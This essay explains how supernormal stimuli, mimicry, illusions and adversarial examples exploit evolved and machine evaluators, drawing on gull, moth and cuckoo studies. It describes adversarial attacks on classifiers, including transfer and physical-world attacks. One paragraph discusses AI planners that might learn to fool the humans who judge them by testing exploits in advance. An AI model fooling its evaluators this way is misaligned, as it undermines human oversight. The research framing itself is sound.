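# How supernormal stimuli, mimicry and illusions exploit evolved evaluators

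## Evaluators, exploits and the limits set by the physical world

Animals, including people, rarely perceive directly what matters to their survival. They judge by cues, such as a colour, taste or shape, that usually accompanied what mattered in the environment where the species evolved. Some physical objects present these cues strongly but lack what the cues stand for. They include supernormal stimuli, which are exaggerated versions of natural stimuli that draw a stronger response than the originals, and mimics, which evolved to resemble a model because other organisms mistake them for it. Optical illusions and factory-made foods raise similar puzzles about people, and since the 2010s computer scientists have also computed images that lead machines to wrong answers.

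The cases differ in who or what found the misleading object and in how freely it could be varied. A programmer can set every pixel of an image to any value, whereas an orchid is limited to what a plant can grow.

### Why judgement runs on cues

Animals use cues in place of knowledge they cannot get in time. A migratory bird has to choose a nesting site quickly, months before it can learn how many young the site will yield. According to *Maladaptive Habitat Selection of a Migratory Passerine Bird in a Human-Modified Landscape*, such birds rely on indirect signs such as vegetation structure.

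Moths at a lamp are the everyday example of a misleading cue. *Why flying insects gather at artificial light* (Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues, 2024) reports 477 field recordings of flying insects, most of them around artificial lights, and motion capture of others in a tent. The insects turned their backs to the lamp rather than steering towards it. The sky has been the brightest part of the view throughout the history of insect flight, even at night, so an insect that keeps its back to the brightest region stays the right way up. The same habit tips an insect sideways beside a lamp, bending its path into an orbit, and turns it over above a lamp, so that it falls to the ground. Insects flew normally beneath a white sheet that reflected ultraviolet light from overhead, but flipped over and crashed when the researchers lit a sheet on the ground instead.

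An *evaluator* is any mechanism that turns sensory input into a judgement or response, and V(x) is the strength of its response to an input x. W is the real worth of the thing judged, on whatever scale evolution (or, for a machine, training) shaped V to track. W is a property of the thing rather than the input, since a wax apple and a real one can send much the same light to the eye. An *exploit* is an input for which V is high while W is low. In the moth's case, V is how strongly its visual system treats a direction as up, and W is how close that direction is to up. Natural selection could correct V only on inputs that ancestors met often enough for mistakes to reduce their number of offspring, and they did not meet lamps that often.

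An object can exploit one evaluator and fail to exploit another in the same brain. According to *Disrupting the Gut–Brain Axis*, people evolved a liking for sweetness because it signalled calories. Calorie-free sweeteners supply the signal without the calories. In an experiment described in *Neural Mechanisms and Alterations of Sweet Sensing*, Frank and colleagues gave people equally sweet solutions of sugar and of the sweetener sucralose. The tasters could not tell them apart, yet only the sugar activated midbrain regions involved in reward.

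### Two ways of searching for an exploit

An *input-space attack* is a search that may set the evaluator's input directly. It usually begins from an ordinary input x₀, say a photograph, and looks for the strongest wrong response nearby:

> maximize V(x) over all x whose distance from x₀ is at most ε

The limit ε is the *perturbation budget*. For a photograph, x is a long list of brightness values, and a common measure of distance is the largest change to any single value. (V here is the response the attacker wants, for instance a network's confidence in a wrong label.)

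A physical process cannot write into that list. It chooses something else, a course of action or a pattern of growth a, which produces a state of the world, which in turn produces an input at somebody's eye, ear or tongue:

> maximize V(input(a)) − cost(a) over all available a

The subtraction assumes that response and cost are measured in the same unit, which might be offspring for a plant and money for a company. An exploit is *physically realizable* if some action or growth produces it at a cost the searcher can bear. Such exploits make up only part of the input space, so the best of them can at most equal the best input overall.

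Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, worked out this relation for attacks on classifiers, using malicious Android apps as their test case. An attacker who edits the classifier's numerical description of an app can write in any permitted value, but one who must deliver a working app can use only the available modifications. The app must also keep its malicious function, look plausible to a human analyst, and survive any filtering before the classifier runs. Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a real evasive app can exist only if an evasive numerical description exists. Such a description guarantees a real evasive app only when the attacker's modifications can produce every permitted change. Otherwise, code added to change one feature also changes others, and these side effects push the result away from the attacker's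 target.

The theorems don't determine how far the best real attack falls short of the best numerical one, and the gap varies by case. For Android apps, the constraints still allowed many attacks. The researchers' program generated thousands of apps that evaded a leading detector, taking a few minutes per app on average.

The budget ε confines an input-space attack to the neighbourhood of x₀, but a physical searcher, such as a plant or a sculptor, has the advantage of searching more widely. If an object ten times the natural size draws the strongest response and can be made, the second formula allows it. A failed attack within a small budget therefore does not rule out a physical exploit farther from x₀.

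In an invented example, a bird swallows berries and scatters the seeds. V is the bird's eagerness to swallow a berry, W is the food energy it gets, and whatever the plant grows uses up some of its resources.

| What reaches the bird's eye | V | W | Cost to the plant | V − cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ripe berry | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Best ripe berry | 8 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Red seed without pulp | 10 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
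| Large glossy seed without pulp | 13 | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| Pattern of light that no plant can produce | 20 | none | not available | not available |

Anyone who could write directly onto the bird's retina would pick the last row and get a response of 20, but no plant can do that. The large glossy seed is the strongest input a plant can produce, but it costs too much, so selection should favour the small red seed, whose response of 10 still beats the best honest berry. If the cost of both fakes rose by 6 points, perhaps because birds learned to avoid plants that had cheated them, the net values would drop to 2 for the small seed and −2 for the large one. The ordinary berry, at 3, would then be the plant's best option.

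### Adversarial examples

Researchers have studied input-space attacks most closely in computer vision. An *adversarial example* is an input optimized to make a classifier give a wrong answer. In the standard demonstration, a change too slight to see makes a network label a picture of a panda as a gibbon. The attacker calculates which direction of change in each pixel raises the network's confidence in the wrong label, takes a small step that way, and repeats up to a set limit. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out that the definition allows visible changes as long as they cause a mistake. If the change had to be invisible, nobody could make an adversarial example for a person, which is what they went on to attempt. An example computed on one network often works on another, so the attacker doesn't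 need access to the target. This effect is called *transfer*. Current systems are still vulnerable. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used openly available models to compute small image changes that misled ten leading commercial models 77.1% of the time on average.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation for why such inputs are so easy to find. They took a network that sorts tiny colour pictures, each a list of 3,072 numbers. Starting from random noise, they adjusted the numbers until the network classified the image as, say, a cat with more than 90% confidence, and they repeated this many times. The resulting images varied in about 3,060 effective dimensions, whereas real photographs of a single class vary in about 10. Because the images the network classes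 as cats spread out in nearly every direction, almost any picture is only a small change away from one of them.

Most of those noise-like "cats" are probably useless to anyone who can only change the physical scene, because no arrangement of objects in front of a camera would produce them. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) points out that digital attacks assume control over the model's input, which is hard to get outside a computer. An attacker without that control must alter the scene and let a camera record it. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) notes that the alterations must then be much larger to survive changes of angle and light.

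In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) photographed perturbed pictures from various distances and angles, and a network identified most of the photographs correctly. They thought adversarial examples might be only a curiosity unless somebody could build ones that worked under most viewing conditions. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) did so in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. They optimized an object's surface pattern for its average effect over many simulated views, with varying rotation, distance, lighting, camera noise and printing error. A network classified their 3D-printed turtle as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and their baseball as an espresso in 59. The pattern generally needs larger changes to work over a wider range of views.

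In later tests on four commercial car models, published methods for hiding road signs mostly failed. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports that of 30 combinations of sign, method and car, 28 failed and two worked every time. This is a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The difference may partly be because the cars store a sign once they have detected it, so a pattern has to hide the sign throughout the approach. Printing can also affect attacks unevenly. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada and colleagues, 2026), one kind of attack made two networks get every answer wrong on screen, but caused no errors in them after printing, scanning and noise removal. Other kinds still fooled other models.

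Physical limits therefore reduce the number of exploits. Arguments about AI planners that might learn to fool the people who judge them depend heavily on how many remain for a capable agent, one that can search widely, test its candidates and pay for materials. A low success rate is less reassuring than it seems, because an agent that can test in advance discards the 28 failures and keeps the two that work. However, the evidence so far comes from artificial networks, whose inner workings an attacker can often inspect. Nobody can do the same calculation on the brain of a gull or a shopper, and the figure of 3,060 dimensions describes an artificial network. For evolved evaluators, the best evidence comes from processes whose exploits had to work in physical materials such as flesh, paint or sugar.

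### Gain, curiosity and accident

That evidence is easy to misread, because inputs that fool an evaluator come about in quite different ways.

Sometimes the process that finds an exploit also benefits from it. Rubin and Kawahara (2023), in *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions*, include a benefit to the deceiver in their definition of deception. Their examples include edible tiger moths whose clicks resemble the warning clicks of toxic species. A moth whose clicks deter a predator leaves more offspring, so selection favors the resemblance until a closer match brings no further gain. According to *Mimicry in motion and morphology*, a mimic's resemblance need only be good enough to fool the receiver. *Aggressive mimicry in a coral reef fish* notes that this depends on the receiver's perception rather than any objective likeness. An established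 case of mimicry is therefore good evidence that evolution can reach an exploit, that its benefits to the mimic can outweigh its drawbacks, and that it can last, but it is poor evidence of how strong an exploit could be, because selection doesn't favor a stronger one unless the mimic benefits further.

Experimenters who use dummies or 3D printers face none of those pressures. Athalye and colleagues made a turtle that an image classifier labels a rifle only to show that it could be done. Experimenters can use materials that no organism grows, they need to succeed only for as long as the experiment lasts, and they can exaggerate a cue well past the point where a mimic would stop. Their results are therefore better evidence than mimicry of how far a response can go, but they don't show whether anything could live off the exploit or whether the evaluator would adapt under steady pressure.

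Evaluators also make errors on unusual inputs that nobody searched for. *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection* describes aquatic insects that lay their eggs on roads and buildings that reflect polarized light more strongly than streams do, where the eggs die. *Comparative cognition for conservationists* gives the example of turtles and seabirds that swallow plastic waste whose colour, shape and motion resemble those of prey. These inputs are technically exploits, because V is high and W is low, but no search process produced them, and none maintains or improves them. They show that an evaluator can fail without anyone trying to make it fail, which is relevant to how rare exploits are, but they don't show what a determined search would find.

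People can exploit an error once they notice it. Written records of people trapping insects with artificial light go back about two thousand years, according to Fabian and colleagues.

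## Tinbergen's supernormal stimuli

Much of what biologists know about exaggerated cues comes from experiments with dummies. From the 1930s, the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen showed animals crude models of rivals, mates, parents and eggs and recorded which ones they responded to. In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (1948), he argued that an innate response always depends on a few features, which he called sign stimuli, and that the animal ignores the rest even when its senses register them. A male stickleback defending its territory attacked rough models with a red underside far more than lifelike ones without the red. A robin attacked a tuft of red breast feathers but ignored a whole stuffed young robin, whose breast was brown. Gulls sat on all sorts of rounded objects that were not eggs.

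Sign stimuli explain why a poor copy can work, but not why a supernormal stimulus works better than the original. Writers have extended the term "supernormal stimulus" to the begging of cuckoo chicks and the appeal of manufactured food, but the best-known example is still a stick that gull chicks peck at.

### Cardboard heads and a red rod

A herring gull chick begs by pecking at its parent's bill, which is yellow with a red patch on the lower half. The parent responds by bringing up food. Tinbergen's 1948 review describes an earlier test by a researcher named Goethe, who showed chicks two stuffed gull heads, one with its red patch painted yellow. Two chicks taken from the nest soon after hatching pecked 66 times at the head with the red patch and 26 times at the other. Chicks also pecked at cherries and at the red rubber soles of shoes.

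Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck published a much larger set of experiments in 1950. They presented newly hatched chicks with a series of model heads, many of them cut from flat cardboard, and counted the pecks at each one. The models differed in a single feature, so any difference in pecks could be attributed to that feature. Neither the shape of the head nor its presence mattered, but a bill that was longer and thinner than a real one drew more pecks than a normal bill. The chicks pecked most at a long, thin red rod with three white rings near its pointed tip, even though it hardly resembled a gull.

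Here V is the chick's rate of pecking and W is the food that pecking brings. The rod scores higher than a parent's head on V but zero on W. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the chick's viewpoint explained the result. A newly hatched chick crouches beneath its parent, and from there the bill looks narrow and the red patch like a long streak. They attributed the effect of the white rings to contrast.

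Their published results on the colour of the patch differed from the original data. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of the Leiden biologist Carel ten Cate, recounts that Tinbergen left data sheets and models behind when he moved from there to Oxford, and that ten Cate later compared the sheets with what Tinbergen had published. In the original data, the chicks pecked more at a bill with a black patch than at one with a red patch. Tinbergen blamed the design of the experiment. He had shown the red-patched model more often than any of the others, and chicks lose interest in a model they keep seeing, so he adjusted the figures to compensate. A 2009 *Nature* news story by John Whitfield, reproduced by the photo diarist Talpa in *The red spot*, reports that Tinbergen disclosed the correction at first but left it out of his books of 1951 and 1953. His later accounts described an experiment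 he never ran, in which every model appeared equally often.

Sixty years later, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues ran that experiment and reported it in *Tinbergen revisited* (2009). They made replicas of the original models and first repeated the flawed procedure, showing the red-patched bill more often than the rest. As in the original data, red did not rank first, and the chicks' interest in the red-patched model fell disproportionately. When they then showed all the models equally often, red moved up to first place and the ranking of the other colours stayed the same.

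Tinbergen had therefore guessed correctly, but for decades a textbook result rested on an adjustment that readers of his books could not see. The adjustment affected the results for patch colour, not those for the red rod. Even so, the episode is a reason to want independent measurements of the rod, particularly since Tinbergen and Perdeck ran no statistical test on it. It also shows that the response wears off quickly, since chicks no more than a few days old peck less at a model simply because they have seen it more often.

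### Measuring the rod again

Ross-Smith's doctoral thesis at Cardiff University, *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (2009), provided better measurements. She studied this close relative of the herring gull on Flat Holm, an island in the Bristol Channel. In one experiment, 31 chicks that had hatched in an incubator, and so had never seen a parent, pecked at a rod an average of 21.74 times in 30 seconds. They pecked at a flat card model of a gull's head in profile 17.13 times. The 27% difference was statistically significant.

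The same experiment tested Tinbergen and Perdeck's explanation that the rod works because it looks like a parent's bill seen from below. If so, a card model of the underside of the head should draw more pecks than the profile, but it drew slightly fewer, at 16.23. Ross-Smith gives further reasons for doubt. Chicks of gull species whose adults have no red spot also prefer such rods, and the preference gets stronger with age, whereas a chick should need the view from below only for its first meal.

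To find out which features matter, Ross-Smith added them to the card head one at a time and showed the resulting heads to 22 more chicks.

| Model | Pecks in 30 seconds | Gain over plain head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain card head | 10.41 | |
| Head with a bill as thin as the rod | 10.50 | 0.09 |
| Head with a bill twice as long | 11.05 | 0.64 |
| Head with a red bill and yellow spot | 13.94 | 3.53 |
| Head with three white stripes on the bill | 17.09 | 6.68 |
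| Red rod with three white stripes | 20.91 | 10.50 |

The white stripes produced most of the gain, and the shape of the bill produced almost none. The four separate gains add up to 10.94, close to the 10.50 that the rod gained by having all four features at once.

This additivity reduces the number of models an experimenter has to test. Four features that can each be present or absent allow 16 different models. When their effects add, the experimenter needs to test only five, the plain head and one model per feature, to know which combination to build. With ten features, 11 models are enough instead of 1,024. Tinbergen and Perdeck could improve one feature at a time and then combine the improvements, so they could find a supernormal rod with a small set of hand-made models and without needing to know anything about the chick's brain.

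The features' effects did not add up when one was left out, though. In a further experiment, Ross-Smith gave each card head three of the rod's four features. The head without stripes drew 14.05 pecks and the head without red drew 17.64, both significantly fewer than the rod's 21.95. The two heads with both stripes and red did about as well as the rod. Even the plain head, which had drawn 10.41 pecks before, now drew 20.09. Ross-Smith suggests that seeing so many attractive models in one session had raised the chicks' general level of pecking, and that the response has a ceiling. Over the three experiments the rod beat the same plain head by 101%, 27% and 9%, and chance could easily account for the 9%. Because V depends on the chick's recent experience as well as on the object in front of it, no single figure for the strength of this supernormal stimulus is worth much.

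It is unclear why the stripes are so powerful, since no large white-headed gull has white stripes on its bill. Ross-Smith favours an explanation based on food. Parents feed very young chicks soft prey, including reddish, segmented ragworms, and a thin red rod with pale rings looks something like a worm. In earlier work by other researchers, chicks called when they saw models of a parent's head but stayed mostly silent while pecking at rods, as if they took the rods for food. Ross-Smith's own chicks tended to choose food items that shared the rod's stripes, colour and thinness. The thesis cannot rule out the possibility that the preference is an accident of how the chick's nervous system is wired. The rod exploits the chick under either explanation, because it is a knitting needle and the chick can't eat it. But if the food explanation is right, the rod is more like a crude worm than an exaggerated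 bill, and it beats the parent's head partly because it appeals to a different evaluator.

Results from other species are less clear. In *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head* (1962), Hailman tried Tinbergen and Perdeck's method on laughing gulls in North Carolina. Nine chicks pecked at a standard cardboard head an average of 26.8 times a minute and at a head with a very long, thin bill 20.7 times. Short and rounded bills drew only about 10 pecks a minute. The long bill's score did not differ significantly from the standard head's score or from the scores of the short and rounded bills. The long bill also seemed to confuse the chicks' aim, because they pecked both at its tip and about halfway along it, roughly where a normal bill would have ended.

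Nine chicks are too few to prove that laughing gulls lack the preference. They ranged from newly hatched to nearly fledged, so most had already learned something about real parents, and the individual counts for the long bill ran from 8 to 46. But Hailman's result does show that an exaggeration that works on one species may not transfer to its relatives. *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura* reports a different pattern, with chicks pecking more at a red beak with a black tip than at a plain red one like their parents'.

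### Eggs and wingbeats

Adult gulls are just as susceptible to exaggeration when they judge eggs. A herring gull that finds an egg outside its nest will roll it back in, and Gerard Baerends, a former student of Tinbergen, used this habit to test what a gull treats as an egg. *L’univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)*, an overview of the research that Baerends and his colleague R. H. Drent led from Groningen, records twelve breeding seasons of fieldwork between 1951 and 1974. The University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, a page about the museum's collection, gives the number of decorated dummies as about two hundred. Some were the size of giant eggs and some were square. Gulls left flat dummies where they were and had little interest in square ones, but they tried hard to retrieve a large dummy with rounded corners.

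In the detailed results, colour and speckling both affected which dummies the gulls retrieved, although the museum says the birds hardly cared about either. Gulls retrieved green dummies most readily, followed by brown, yellow, blue and red, even though brown is the closest to the usual colour of their own eggs. They also preferred more speckles to fewer, small speckles to large ones, and strong contrast between the speckles and the background. Size probably mattered more than any of these features, which would explain the museum's summary. As with the chicks, the effects of the features roughly added up, so Baerends and Drent could combine them. No gull lays a green egg with dense dark speckles, normal proportions and one and a half times the usual size, but a dummy like this turned out to be supernormal.

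The colour result makes more sense if the gull adds up points for several features, and the points for one feature can keep rising beyond the value found in real eggs. It is harder to explain if the gull compares an object with a stored picture of its own egg, because that picture would be brown.

Supernormal stimuli also affect insects. In the 1950s, Magnus studied male silver-washed fritillaries, butterflies that recognise females partly by the flashing of their patterned wings. Ross-Smith's review of supernormality cites his finding that an artificial pattern flashing faster than a female's wings attracted the males more strongly. An experimenter can easily raise the flicker rate beyond what a female can match, because her muscles and the demands of flight limit how fast she can beat her wings.

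### Why exaggeration works

Selection had little chance to correct gulls' response to giant eggs, just as it had little chance to correct moths' response to lamps. Suppose there are many pebbles a little smaller than an egg around a gull's nest, but almost no egg-shaped objects larger than an egg. Selection then works against gulls that accept objects that are too small, because they waste effort on stones, but not against gulls that would accept objects that are too large, because they almost never encounter any. Preferring the biggest egg-shaped object therefore works as well as knowing the exact size of an egg, except when a biologist offers the gull a giant dummy egg.

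Some animals prefer traits that their species has never had, which shows how many of an animal's responses selection can leave untested. Female least auklets, small seabirds of the North Pacific, prefer males with a crest on the head, according to one study that Ross-Smith reviews. Male least auklets have no crest, though males of related species do.

A lack of selection permits a preference for exaggeration but does not produce one. Staddon (1975), in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*, pointed to selection being lopsided, with mistakes harmful only on one side of the natural value. He compared this to *peak shift*, a well-known effect in animal learning. Scientific American's *Extreme Function* explains the effect with a rat that gets cheese for choosing a rectangle over a square. The rat then responds even more strongly to a longer, thinner rectangle than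 to the one it was trained on, because the new shape is less like the square.

The traditional explanation involves two overlapping curves. Reward builds up a tendency to respond, which is strongest at the rewarded value and spreads to similar values. The lack of reward builds up a tendency to hold back, centred on the unrewarded value, which spreads in the same way. The animal's behaviour follows the difference. Let x be some measurable feature, such as length, with the rewarded value at 5 and the unrewarded one at 4. If the two curves are Gaussian (bell-shaped) with a width of 1, and the inhibition is 0.6 times as high as the excitation, the net response is

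> R(x) = exp(−(x − 5)²/2) − 0.6 × exp(−(x − 4)²/2)

| x | Excitation | Inhibition | Net response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (unrewarded) | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 5 (rewarded) | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 5.35 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

The strongest response comes at about 5.35, a value the animal has never seen. Moving from 5 to 5.35 reduces excitation only a little, because the excitation curve is nearly flat around its peak, but it reduces inhibition much more. For an inherited response, selection over generations replaces the training sessions. Ancestors that responded at 5 left more offspring, and ancestors that responded at 4 left fewer.

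In this model, exaggerating the stimulus gains an exploiter little. The peak response is only about 10% stronger than the response to the rewarded value of 5, and beyond about 5.7 the response is weaker than it was at 5. The two training values must also be close together. If the inhibition were centred at 2 instead of 4, the peak would lie at 5.02, a shift too small to notice. So the rat would show the effect only if the rectangle it learned to choose was fairly close to a square.

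The two-curve account has competitors. *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, for example, aims to derive the same effects from how the sense organs register stimuli, without separate gradients of excitation and inhibition. The choice between theories matters less for what an exploit can achieve than the shape of the response curve. Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed evidence on that shape from experiments in psychology and animal behaviour, covering insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, including people. They found no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormality. The patterns were much the same for learned and inherited responses, and across the senses.

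The kind of change did make a difference. Some changes rearrange a constant amount of stimulation, as when the same amount of light falls on different receptors in the eye. The response then follows a bell-shaped curve that peaks close to familiar values, and the peak is not much higher than the response to those values, as in the table. Other changes increase the total stimulation, as when a sound gets louder. The response then often keeps rising, and an unfamiliar stimulus can draw a considerably stronger response than any familiar one. An exploit can therefore strengthen the response more by raising the intensity than by rearranging a pattern.

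### Where the preference stops

Most of the measured curves show preference falling once a feature is exaggerated past some point, so animals don't always want more of what they like. Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj (2005), in *Peak Shift Discrimination Learning as a Mechanism of Signal Evolution*, describe peak shift as a directional preference with a limit, and Ross-Smith makes the same point about supernormality in general.

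Ross-Smith offered 54 chicks red rods of seven diameters. Pecking rose from 13.30 pecks in 30 seconds for a 1 mm rod to 18.61 for a 3 mm rod, stayed about level at 4.5 mm and fell to 15.66 at 12 mm. The rod differs from a bill partly in being thin, yet the thinnest rod drew the fewest pecks, perhaps because the chicks had trouble seeing it. Adding stripes also increased pecking only up to a point. Chicks strongly preferred a red strip with three white stripes to a plain one, by 16.30 pecks to 1.40 when the stripes were 3 mm wide. Covering the whole strip with stripes brought no consistent further gain, and making the three stripes 6 mm wide reduced their appeal to most chicks.

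Newly hatched domestic chicks look for something to follow, and they prefer larger objects only up to a limit. Freeland, Emmerson and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing preferences for adult versus juvenile features in young animals*, cite an experiment in which chicks responded most to balls 10 to 20 cm across, about the size of a hen, and less to balls of 5 cm or of 25 cm and more. In their own experiment, 35 of the 46 chicks that made a choice went first to a single large red square rather than to five small red ones with the same total area. When the squares were yellow, however, more chicks went first to the small ones. The appeal of size evidently depended on colour, so the effects of different features do not always add together.

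Even for intensity, more isn't always better. In *Brightness Dependence of Colour Preferences in Herring Gull Chicks* (1970), Delius and Thompson let chicks choose between a red panel and a green one while varying the brightness of each. The chicks chose red in 69% to 81% of trials, and dimming it tenfold made no significant difference. Green was less attractive at one intermediate brightness than at brighter or dimmer levels. Ghirlanda and Enquist's rule describes a common pattern, but an experimenter would still have to check it for each evaluator and feature.

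An exploit can work even if exaggerating a feature helps only up to a point. The 3 mm rod, which had the most effective diameter tested, beat the card head in two of Ross-Smith's three comparisons. But a searcher cannot find the best value by pushing the feature as far as it will go. It has to try several values and keep the best, which for the rod's diameter meant testing seven knitting needles.

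Gulls have never evolved white stripes on their bills, although stripes on a card head raised pecking by about two thirds. Such stripes are physically possible, since the razorbill, a more distant relative, has one. Ross-Smith suggests that gulls lack them because pecking uses the chick's energy, and a chick transfixed by the bill might fail to switch its attention to the food. The red spot may also show other adults that its owner is well fed and healthy, which white stripes could not do, because the spot's pigment comes from the diet. Extra pecks don't help a parent once the food has arrived, since it gains only when its chick eats.

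## Brood parasites and the parents they deceive

About 1% of bird species are brood parasites, according to the University of Cambridge. They lay their eggs in the nests of other species, called hosts, which raise the young. *Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event* notes that the habit has evolved independently in seven lineages. The knitting needles that gull chicks peck at did not harm the chicks' ancestors, but many small birds have lost whole broods to cuckoos. Selection therefore improves both the parasites' deception and the hosts' ability to detect it.

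The common cuckoo is the best-known example. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999), a review of the field, describes how the female visits a nest in the afternoon, removes one egg, lays her own and leaves, all in under ten seconds. Her chick hatches first. When it is a few hours old, still naked and blind, it pushes the other eggs and chicks out of the nest. The hosts feed it for about 20 days in the nest and two more weeks outside, even as it grows to six times their weight.

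A cuckoo has to exploit two of its host's evaluators in turn. The first is egg recognition, where V is the host's readiness to keep an egg. The second is the response to begging, where V is the rate at which the host brings food. In both cases W is the gain to the host's own reproduction, which is zero at best for a cuckoo's egg or chick.

### Measuring eggs in a bird's own vision

Cuckoo eggs resemble host eggs about as closely as the hosts' behaviour requires. Common cuckoos are divided into strains, each of which favours one host species. Most European hosts reject eggs unlike their own, and Davies and his colleague Michael Brooke found that the strains using these hosts lay eggs that match reasonably well. The dunnock does not reject odd eggs, and the cuckoos that use it lay pale brown, densely spotted eggs, although its own are plain turquoise. Birds that cuckoos cannot use, because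 they nest in holes or feed their chicks on seeds, rarely reject odd eggs, which suggests that hosts evolved rejection as a defence against cuckoos.

For a long time researchers judged these matches by eye, but people see colour differently from birds. A bird has four types of cone cell for colour, including one sensitive to ultraviolet or violet light, where a person has three. To estimate what a host sees, researchers measure the share of light that the shell reflects at each wavelength, R(λ). They multiply it by the light falling on the nest, I(λ), and by the sensitivity of each cone type, S(λ), and add up the results:

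> cone catch = ∫ R(λ) × I(λ) × S(λ) dλ

The four cone catches place the egg at a point in the bird's colour space. Researchers measure the distance between two eggs in just noticeable differences, and a bird should be unable to distinguish colours less than 1 unit apart. They compare markings with other tools, such as NaturePatternMatch, a program by Stoddard, Kilner and Town that identifies individual features of a pattern and records their size and orientation.

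Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *When perfection isn't enough*, applied these methods to the African cuckoo and its host in Zambia, the fork-tailed drongo. The average background colours of the two species' eggs differed by only 0.12 units in hue and 0.56 in brightness. The markings differed clearly in just one respect, how much of the shell they covered. A statistical classifier that used both colour and pattern identified 65% of the cuckoo eggs and 67% of the drongo eggs, when guessing would have got half of them right. The researchers themselves sometimes overlooked a cuckoo egg until it hatched. (The calculation used the cone sensitivities of a peafowl, which has a similar type of colour vision, so the distances are estimates.)

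### Why a near-perfect copy still fails

A drongo compares an egg with her own eggs, not with the average drongo egg. Each female lays one type of egg all her life, but the types vary greatly between females, from white to reddish brown and from plain to heavily blotched. Biologists call this individual pattern an egg *signature*. Cuckoo eggs vary over the same range, but each cuckoo also lays only one type, so her egg will match the eggs in few of the nests she visits.

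To find out how drongos decide which eggs to reject, Lund and colleagues swapped one egg in each of 114 nests for another drongo's egg, choosing close matches where they could. The owners rejected 76. The overall difference across five measures of pattern predicted rejection better than the difference in any single trait, so matching one trait would not be enough for a cuckoo egg to be accepted. The researchers then paired real cuckoo and drongo eggs at random 1,000 times. Their model predicted that drongos would reject 93.7% of the cuckoo eggs. The predicted rate was 35.9% if every drongo laid the average drongo egg and every cuckoo the average cuckoo egg.

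These figures come from 28 cuckoo eggs and a model that explains only about 30% of the variation in how drongos responded, so the gap between them is more reliable than either number. If the 93.7% rejection rate is about right, a cuckoo that lays 20 eggs a year would have 1.26 accepted and, after losses to nest predators, would produce only about one chick every four years. The same calculation for a common cuckoo gives more than five chicks a year. African cuckoos are nevertheless fairly common, perhaps because they live long or because cuckoos move in from places where drongos are less discriminating.

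Egg signatures are most useful when their features vary independently. Three features with four variants each allow 64 kinds of egg if they combine freely, but only four if each variant of one feature always comes with the same variant of the others. In *Hosts of avian brood parasites have evolved egg signatures*, Caves, Stevens and colleagues (2015) measured how unpredictable eggs are across nine aspects of colour, pattern and brightness, and concluded that parasitised species have evolved eggs that carry more information about who laid them.

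The cuckoo finch, another African parasite, faces the same difficulty with its host the tawny-flanked prinia, a small warbler. Spottiswoode and Stevens (2011), in *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*, describe cuckoo finches laying without regard to the type of egg already in the nest and losing many eggs as a result. *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?* summarises earlier work in which the same two researchers found that differences in colour, marking size and the spread of markings over the shell all predicted rejection. These were the traits in which host and parasite eggs differed most, so the hosts were using the most informative cues.

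Parasites whose eggs match the host's more closely lose fewer of them, so selection should improve the match over time. Dixit, Lund and colleagues (2023), in *Chase-away evolution maintains imperfect mimicry in a brood parasite–host system*, tested this with 414 prinia eggs and 162 cuckoo finch eggs from 1970 to 2020. Prinia eggs have more complex patterns than cuckoo finch eggs, and a prinia is more likely to reject an egg when the difference in complexity is larger. Cuckoo finch eggs became more complex over the 50 years, but so did prinia eggs, and the two rates did not detectably differ. A classifier using only complexity assigned 72% of the older eggs and 70% of the recent ones to the correct species. The study is correlational, although the researchers argue that climate and predators are unlikely causes of the changes. If they are right, cuckoo finch eggs evolved quickly but did not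 become measurably better matches, because prinia eggs were changing too.

Some flaws in the copy survive simply because the host doesn't respond to them. Every prinia egg has fine scribbles of pigment that cuckoo finch eggs lack, and people can tell the two apart by them. Dixit, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Combined measures of mimetic fidelity explain imperfect mimicry*, painted scribbles on cuckoo finch eggs and put them in prinia nests. The prinias rejected 11 of 17 scribbled eggs, 8 of 14 with painted blotches and 8 of 13 brushed only with water. The groups are too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the scribbles clearly didn't keep most of the eggs from being rejected. Birds are typically about ten times less sensitive to contrast than people, so prinias may not even see a difference that people find obvious.

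### One chick that sounds like a brood

Hosts of the common cuckoo that inspect eggs carefully will still feed a chick that looks nothing like their own. The cuckoo chick's problem is getting enough food. A lone cuckoo in the nest of a reed warbler, a small marsh bird, gets about as much food as an average brood of warbler chicks. Its size alone does not explain this. In experiments published in 1998, Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble replaced warbler broods with a single blackbird or song thrush chick as heavy as a cuckoo, and the warblers fed it less than they would a cuckoo.

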